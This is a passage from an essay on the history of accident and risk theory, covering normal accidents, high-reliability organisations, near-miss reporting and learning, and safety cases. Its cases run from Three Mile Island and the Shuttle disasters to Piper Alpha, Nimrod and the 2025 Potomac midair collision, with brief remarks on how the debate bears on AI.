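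Risk rankings fail when analysts leave out the main danger or badly misjudge one of the risks they list. NRC historians observe that fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but that analysts still needed imagination to identify the important ways a reactor could fail. The 1975 study ranked earthquakes as a negligible risk. Lewis and colleagues doubted that ranking in 1978, and an earthquake struck Fukushima in 2011.

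## The dispute over whether accidents can be foreseen, 1979 to 2014

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems, analysts could never foresee every danger, even if they searched harder each time a risk estimate missed one. His critics pointed to organisations that seemed to run such systems with few accidents. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people should depend less on foresight and more on their ability to recover.

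### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and published an early version of his argument in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He counted four failures in the accident, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any of the four if it had occurred alone. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

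He developed the argument in *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 book, and restated it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. It has four premises:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so every part of a system sometimes fails.
2. In some systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand in time. Perrow calls this *interactive complexity*.
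3. In some systems, one failure quickly sets off others, with no slack or delay that would let anyone stop them. This is *tight coupling*.
4. Extra safeguards bring extra parts and connections, which can fail in new ways.

Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have designed out. He called this a *normal accident*, meaning that it follows from the way the system is built, however rarely it happens. His chart of industries puts the danger in one corner:

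| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When a dam gives way, the water can't be held back, but everyone can see what went wrong. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A failure in a reactor is hard to understand and also leaves little room for delay or substitution.

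The second premise is plausible because a large system has far more combinations of parts than parts. A system with *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs, as well as more than 166 million groups of three. Nobody can examine them all. Adding one safety device creates another 1,000 pairs. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, and designers can keep it that way by separating them. But a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another connects two stages that could have been separate.

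*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example of the fourth premise. The partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966 began when a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature.

Perrow also thought that managers could not solve the problem by reorganising, because a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central and local control at the same time. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so decisions have to come from the people at the top, who alone can see the whole system. But the operators also need the freedom to act, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He therefore wanted society to abandon the systems that could cause catastrophes, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler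 interactions and looser coupling.

### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

At the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control, an electricity grid and two aircraft carriers because all of them seemed to have few serious accidents despite great danger. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a recollection that such groups were interesting because, for them, "the first error was the last trial".

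In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) called flight operations at sea the most extreme of the activities they studied. Crews are young and constantly changing, yet they land aircraft on a short moving deck, day and night. The researchers attributed this partly to the way authority shifts. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but during a landing the lowest-ranking sailor can wave an aircraft off. At least three people control the setting of the gear that catches each plane. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later described the habits of high-reliability organisations, including a preoccupation with small failures and a distrust of simple explanations.

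The reply to Perrow is that these systems are complex and tightly coupled, yet have very few accidents because of their shared practices. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, and her colleagues dispute every step of this argument. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), they point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes an accident. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. If these systems are loosely coupled, their safety is what Perrow would predict.

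The claim that highly reliable organisations have few accidents is also weaker than it sounds. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Airlines worldwide have operated about 100,000 flights a day in recent years. If one in 10,000 crashed, there would be ten crashes a day, yet a single airline could easily complete 10,000 flights in a row without one. Dulac and colleagues add that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other dangerous activities.

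The researchers also chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not tell whether unsafe ones followed the same practices. An organisation can lose the high-reliability label, but if researchers withdraw it after an accident, no accident can count against the theory. In February 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. According to an article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two of the crew did not question what their captain was doing, and the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours.

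### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history seemed to count against Perrow's theory, because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan searched military records to see whether the organisation had behaved as either theory predicted.

| | High-reliability research | Normal accident theory |
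|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with output, careers and pride |
| Backups | They catch individual errors | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | It prepares crews for emergencies | It cannot cover events that nobody imagined |
| Learning | Organisations correct their mistakes | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air force base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm system wrongly, so it rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters into the air. The pilots had been told there would be no drills, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

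In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring an early-warning radar station there so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the station and a bomb had detonated, headquarters would have seen what looked like the start of an attack. Planners had not worked out how this safeguard could cause the kind of false warning it was meant to prevent.

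Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that training was often ineffective and that the organisations involved frequently failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made things worse. Perrow's theory had concentrated on the structure of the technology, and Sagan strengthened it by explaining how rival interests inside an organisation weaken its safety work.

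Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses can be read as proof of luck or of strong defences. The overall record cannot settle which reading is right. By the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the annual risk was below about 5 per cent, even assuming the risk was constant. Individual cases are more informative. At Volk Field, the planned safeguards had already failed when the officer reached the runway, so that near miss is hard to count as evidence of strong defences.

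### Is Perrow's theory testable?

Perrow's claim that an accident is inevitable is difficult to refute. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* makes the logical objection that complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, so some event must still set the accident off. The likelihood of an accident then depends on how often such events occur. Over enough years, any constant risk above zero makes an accident almost certain. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. A long record without accidents therefore does not contradict Perrow, but a government deciding whether to build cannot get the annual risk from his theory.

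Perrow also admitted, in a footnote, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how many system accidents it had. If so, his chart cannot explain those accidents. He said researchers would have to test the scheme on other systems, using stricter definitions.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records. Airliners and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner but have few accidents, while mines and refineries have many. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Perrow places chemical plants beside reactors and attributes most mining accidents to the failure of single components, which he considers preventable.

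That defence narrows Perrow's theory. He says that large, avoidable mistakes caused the *Challenger* accident, the Chernobyl explosion, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. None of these was a normal accident in his sense. If he is right, better management could have prevented some of the worst industrial disasters of the 1980s, and his argument for abandoning technologies applies to a smaller share of the danger.

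His observation about Bhopal may be more useful than the claim that accidents are inevitable. After the leak, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses was favourable. At 95 per cent confidence, 17 releases without a disaster are still consistent with up to about one in six such releases becoming one.

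### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his earlier claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. In the letter, *Trial Without Error*, he opposed a rule against trying anything without a guarantee that it will go right.

His first argument is that people learn by making errors and correcting them, so a rule against error also forbids the learning that would make later attempts safer. First models are rarely reliable, and later users benefit from the faults that pioneers discover. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a rule. The history of boilers partly supports him, since engineers did learn from explosions, but thousands of people died while owners ignored what engineers already knew.

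He next argued that prevention is expensive. People can imagine endlessly more dangers than have ever appeared, and ruling out each one takes money and staff. Small firms cannot afford this, so large organisations take over and everyone comes to depend on the same few designs. When something unexpected happens, it does more damage, and less money and fewer staff are left to deal with it.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky added that safety and danger come from the same things. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but regular running lowers the overall risk. Banning running to prevent those heart attacks would also remove this protection. Wildavsky and Wildavsky make a similar point in *Risk and Safety* about aspirin and some vitamins, which are good for people in small amounts and bad for them in large ones.

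They also argue that trial and error makes societies richer, and that richer people are safer. They quote an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such comparisons may overstate the effect of income on safety, because healthy people also tend to earn more.

Wildavsky thought prevention, which he called *anticipation*, works when people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without causing something worse. A town that floods every spring can build a levee. Where people lack that knowledge, he preferred *resilience*, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur.

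Resilience has to be built beforehand, unlike merely reacting, which means waiting for an accident and then repairing the fault that caused it. A resilient organisation already has resources that suit many emergencies, such as money, knowledge, energy and good communications. A hospital with spare beds, its own generators and staff trained for several jobs can cope with a train crash or an epidemic without having predicted either. Wildavsky recommended using several sources of energy, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been likely to dominate the industry.

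Resilience still requires some foresight, because someone has to decide how many spare beds are enough, and the beds cost money even if nobody uses them. But the forecast can be much less detailed. As Dulac and colleagues note, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing every reason it might sink.

### A danger that is unpredictable and permanent

Wildavsky's scheme depends on how much people know about a danger. It becomes harder to apply when they also ask whether they could recover:

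| | People could recover | People could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, with a known remedy | Prevent it if that is cheap, as with pipes that freeze in winter | Prevent it, as with a weak dam above a town |
| Unpredictable | Rely on resilience, as with a new till that misprices goods | The hard case, such as a new pesticide that wipes out a species nobody knew it harmed |

Wildavsky recognised the difficulty before Three Mile Island. He and Weiner accepted the need to anticipate disasters of this kind, but added that the disasters people might imagine are potentially limitless. A society could overlook the disaster that destroys it, or exhaust itself preparing for disasters that never come. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest after they occurred.

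This permits anticipation in the hard case but doesn't explain how it could work. Wildavsky himself says that people can prevent a harm only if they know something about it and have a remedy, and in this case they have neither. Advocates of trial and error for AI, who later borrowed his argument, have to deal with the same missing explanation.

He did offer some help by recommending many small trials, which expose people to small dangers so that they can avoid larger ones. This works if the damage grows with the size of the trial, as when a new heating system is tested in one street and can harm only that street. The approach fails if a small trial can do as much damage as a large one, as the escape of a new infectious organism might. In the 1970s, the regulators of recombinant DNA research anticipated that danger and required containment before they allowed experiments, which made trial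 and error safe enough to begin.

### Collingridge and the cost of changing course

Learning from an error also does little good if nobody can correct it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described a dilemma in which people lose the power to control a technology as they gain the knowledge to use that power. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the car thought the worst problem was dust from unsealed roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities, they had built their working lives around cars.

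A simple calculation shows how delay causes this. Suppose that a country orders ten power stations of the same design every year. Each takes eight years to build, and a serious flaw appears after four years of operation. By the time engineers discover it in the first station, the country has ordered

10 × (8 + 4) = 120 stations

A baker who finds a fault in a new recipe after one day throws away one day's bread.

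Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to choose technologies whose faults they could find quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. This advice fits Wildavsky's preference for variety, but it also requires people at the start to protect their ability to change course later, even though they have the least evidence then that they will need it and a less flexible design may be cheaper.

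### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson thinks Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assume that accidents happen because something fails. *Reliability* is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while *safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can therefore produce chemicals reliably and still be unsafe because it poisons its neighbours.

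NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although none of its parts had broken. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, as its instructions required. A backup computer running the same software would have shut them off too. Leveson and colleagues explain that the designers had not considered how the legs and the engine controls would affect each other.

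They agree with Perrow that backups can mislead. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA's managers were reassured by a second rubber seal in the rocket joint, but when the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too. But they disagree that safety measures must make a system more complicated. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, isolate parts that do not need to interact, or shape two plugs differently so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

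Perrow also listed redesign among the remedies, which narrows his disagreement with Leveson, but he doubted that companies would pay for it. He described Canada's CANDU reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Leveson accepts that engineers often choose tight coupling because it improves performance. She treats this as a trade-off that people can make differently, whereas Perrow expected competition to keep pushing them toward tight coupling.

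She objects to the high-reliability researchers' faith in people on the spot. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely wave off a landing aircraft because the sky around the ship is nearly empty. When a pilot abandons a landing at a busy airport, the aircraft may fly towards another that is taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot's decision can be the right response to the danger in view but create another that the pilot cannot see. To prevent this, the pilot needs information about the whole system, or the system needs a design that keeps the aircraft apart.

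### Hollnagel's Safety-II

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel put more trust in ordinary workers. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he used *Safety-I* to mean the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and *Safety-II* to mean the aim of having as many as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators usually study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel thought studying the successes would show how people adjust to missing tools, unclear instructions and changing conditions.

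Accident investigators need to know how people work on normal days. If workers skipped a check before 80 per cent of accidents, that is not evidence that skipping it causes accidents if they also skip it on 80 per cent of all days. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, accept this point. They also observe that when workers protest by following every rule exactly, the work slows down or stops, so bending rules must be part of how it normally gets done.

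Even so, Ale and colleagues, who write as specialists in industrial risk, think Safety-II is dangerous as a replacement for older methods. If people rely on correcting errors as they arise, an error must happen first, and it may be fatal to a person, a group or a company even if society survives. A society may be resilient enough to rebuild a collapsed bridge, but that does not make a bridge that is likely to collapse acceptable. They fear that engineers who trust operators to cope will stop analysing what could go wrong.

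They use the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, to show that successful improvisation can hide danger. Airlines routinely diverted flights to small airfields, took off in poor visibility and paired pilots with very different levels of experience. Each practice usually helped keep flights moving, but at Tenerife all three combined. Someone studying earlier successes might have recorded these practices as good adaptations.

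Ale and colleagues would rather look for trouble in records of normal operation. British railway researchers, for example, have combined records of trains passing red signals with data on ordinary train movements. They can then see which conditions make the error more likely and change those conditions before the error causes a collision.

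## Near misses, investigations and safety cases, 1976 to 2025

American aviation began collecting warnings from everyday operations in 1976, after a crash that had been preceded by a similar near miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain.

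The United pilots learned how close they had come only after landing. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that they told their company, which issued a cautionary notice, but nobody had a way to pass the warning to other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had heard about the incident and said it did not know what to do with the information.

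### Confessing to NASA

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA opened the system on 15 April 1976. Pilots send most of the reports, but controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also send them.

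The FAA protects people who report to NASA in two ways. It may not use a report as evidence against its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported the event within ten days. The waiver covers only unintentional mistakes by people with no other violation in the previous five years. Some pilots call the system a "Get Out of Jail Free" card, according to General Aviation News' *Increasing safety one report at a time* (2012).

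At least two analysts, typically experienced pilots or controllers, read each report and look for urgent hazards. They may telephone the author for details. If they find a hazard, they alert someone who can correct it, such as an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer. They then remove names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database, where the airport often appears as "ZZZ". NASA also publishes selected reports in a monthly newsletter.

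NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Anonymity encourages people to report but makes follow-up harder, because analysts can't contact whoever filed a report once they have removed the name. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on the programme, identifies the limits on immunity and confidentiality as the main obstacles to improving it.

The number of reports filed each year rose from about 3,000 in the early years to about 61,000 by 2012. People choose whether to report, so the total depends on their trust in the system as well as on the number of near misses, and the increase does not mean that flying became 20 times as dangerous. The reports are better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is.

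### Why investigators work apart from regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft and employs air traffic controllers, so it may be partly at fault in an accident. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents, and in 1975 removed it from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The Board can therefore criticise the FAA without the Department's permission.

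Investigators also try to keep their work separate from blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air crash investigation is to prevent accidents, and American law bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses may say less if they expect their words to be used against them, and an investigator looking for a culprit may stop at the pilot's mistake without looking for what led to it.

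This independence also means that the Board can only recommend changes. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the Board asked the FAA to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns pilots of nearby traffic. The FAA replied in November 2024 that it would not pursue further requirements at that time, according to the Board chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

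### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry had also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so no fuel melted. The operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about this when they made the same mistake 18 months later.

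American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant, works out which matter elsewhere, and tells the other operators what to change. About every two years, it sends a team of around 20 people, some on loan from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks. They watch crews at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is stricter than the legal minimum.

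The team grades the plant from 1 to 5 and reports privately to its chief executive. INPO discloses the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses poor performers in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators accept this scrutiny because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* discusses INPO and its international counterpart, WANO, among the private organisations that help the industry learn from accidents.

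Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but regulators tightened their rules over the same period, and the two effects are hard to separate. INPO's inspections can miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had caught it. Because INPO keeps its findings confidential, outsiders have little chance to notice what its teams overlook.

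### Do organisations learn from failure?

Space launches offer a good test of how organisations learn from failure, because a failed launch is hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They tested separately how well each organisation's past successes and past failures predicted its later performance. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

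Such a study can't fully separate learning from other explanations. Governments may close programmes that keep failing, leaving the better ones in the data. An organisation that has had unusually bad luck will also tend to do better afterwards even if it changes nothing.

Studies of airlines support the same conclusion but show that learning depends on the kind of event. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that airlines later had fewer accidents if their earlier errors had varied causes. They thought that people searched more deeply when causes varied, but were more likely to settle for simple answers, such as blaming the pilot, when errors were similar. The benefit was mainly limited to specialised airlines.

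Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley later compared accidents with near misses at American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses in which the danger was not obvious. The researchers compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain this pattern.

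### How a near miss can encourage risk

Experiments suggest why people ignore the less obvious warnings. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but gave the manager of the failed mission a different rating.

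In further experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive when bad weather might damage its wheels. Those who received an extra paragraph about earlier near misses chose to drive more often. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is small, so becoming slightly bolder can be rational. Suppose that an engineer thinks a rocket's chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Her average estimate is 5.5 per cent. A rocket with the higher risk would survive three flights about 73 per cent of the time, and one with the lower risk about 97 per cent. After three successful flights, the chance that the rocket has the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to

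0.73 / (0.73 + 0.97) ≈ 43 per cent

Her average estimate falls only to about 4.9 per cent. If the rocket came back from one of those flights with unexpected damage, she might reasonably raise her estimate instead.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Similarly, Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) found that people who read about an earlier hurricane near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about it. A near miss with visible damage did not have this effect.

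### O-rings and foam on the Space Shuttle

NASA's managers mistook damage in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets for evidence of a safety margin. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings. On the second flight, in 1981, it burned part of one, and more damage followed on later flights. The joints held, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. They claimed a safety factor of three because the ring had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. Richard Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

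On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. In weighing the evidence, people had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
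|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. The near misses were useful evidence of the danger, but only to someone who compared them with the flights without damage.

NASA repeated the error with the insulating foam that broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank. The original requirements allowed no debris to strike the spacecraft, yet investigators later found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece dented part of a booster. Managers did not classify this as a serious anomaly, and NASA launched *Columbia* three months later. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of warning signs the *normalisation of deviance*. In NASA's *Critical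 Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also blames budget and schedule pressure and poor communication between layers of the agency.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Madsen on two decades of uncrewed NASA missions. The research found that people recorded near misses more thoroughly when leaders stressed the importance of both the project and safety. *Columbia* flew when NASA was recording few near misses.

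### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Reporting systems depend on someone noticing a danger and someone else acting on it. Regulators can also require a company to show that it has looked for dangers itself. Britain extended this approach to its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a loose plate. That evening another pump stopped, and the night shift started the first pump without knowing its valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could not withstand an explosion. Crews had switched the firefighting pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire, and the heat then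 burst the gas pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the living quarters to be evacuated.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster, but Cullen found the visit too superficial to test the platform's safety. Inspectors had mostly checked equipment against detailed rules. A company could comply with those rules without anyone working out how a fire would spread or how the crew would escape.

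Cullen recommended that each operator produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its platform is safe enough for its intended use. Nuclear plants and some chemical works in Britain already had similar documents, and AI developers have since borrowed the idea. Regulations introduced in 1992 made it illegal to operate a platform without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive had accepted. The operator now had to show that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them, rather than leaving an inspector to find a broken rule. The government also took responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production.

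Part of a safety case for a platform might run:

- **Claim:** the crew can survive a large gas fire and leave the platform.
- **Argument:** the shelter will protect them for longer than the evacuation takes.
- **Evidence:** the walls withstood a test fire for two hours, and in drills everyone left within 50 minutes.

A critical reader can then challenge each part, for example by objecting that an explosion might damage the walls before the fire starts, or that the drills might have taken place in daylight and calm seas.

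British law also requires operators to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*. An operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that a blast wall would cut the annual chance of an explosion that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and that the platform will operate for another 25 years. The wall would prevent an average of

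50 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 1 death

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive valued preventing one death at about £1 million. The operator would have to build a wall costing £1 million, and probably one costing £2 million. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of 1 in 1,000, which usually comes from the operator, who has to pay for the wall.

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. By the rule of three, 36 years without one show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual risk is below about 8 per cent.

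### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe beside one of the tanks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. They so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. The ministry's staff and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, then failed to check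 the documents properly.

The fire hazard dated from the aircraft's design and later modifications, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found it. The RAF had also had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod without destroying it. The belief that the aircraft was safe made it easier to treat the burst as an isolated fault.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write more of them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Leveson doubts that such changes are enough, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. A regulator can reduce the bias by giving that job to a separate team, but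 the team needs enough time and expertise to challenge people who know the system much better.

### The collision over the Potomac

By 2025 American aviation had most of the protections it had lacked in 1974, including several reporting systems and automatic records of close encounters. On the night of 29 January that year, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft.

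The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River and under the approach to one of the runways. Helicopters on the route were supposed to stay below 200 feet. Even one that did so and kept to the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it strayed west. The collision happened at about 278 feet. Some Army pilots told investigators they had thought the published altitudes kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that.

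The controller relied on the helicopter crew to see and avoid the jet. The crew twice said they had it in sight, and a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing most of an instruction to pass behind it. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned of traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but it was designed not to order evasive manoeuvres so close to the ground. Homendy reports that a type of receiving equipment the FAA had declined to require would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

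Pilots, controllers and automatic systems had recorded the danger for years:

| Source | Period | Close encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports from pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
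| FAA system for detecting risk | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Evasive orders from cockpit systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles |

Even 348 encounters within 500 feet without a collision would have shown, at 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 116 such encounters end in a collision. The radar data contained an average of 5.6 such encounters a month, so that record was consistent with a collision as often as every 21 months. This is only a rough guide, because the encounters were not all equally dangerous.

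Few people looked at the evidence together. The FAA had not used its radar data to track these encounters. Its detection system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the reports as a near mid-air collision. The airline could not see the FAA's best data. The Army did not take part in the main programme for sharing such data, and helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered alarms in airliners.

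Local controllers had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route. The group made similar proposals in later years, and members recalled that managers gave little explanation for not adopting them. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground where aircraft might collide.

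The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and faults the FAA for failing to act in time on the data it had. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision. Unlike the United crew's warning in 1974, which never reached the pilots who needed it, the warnings in Washington had reached the agency that could move the route.

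### The bearing on UPS Flight 2976

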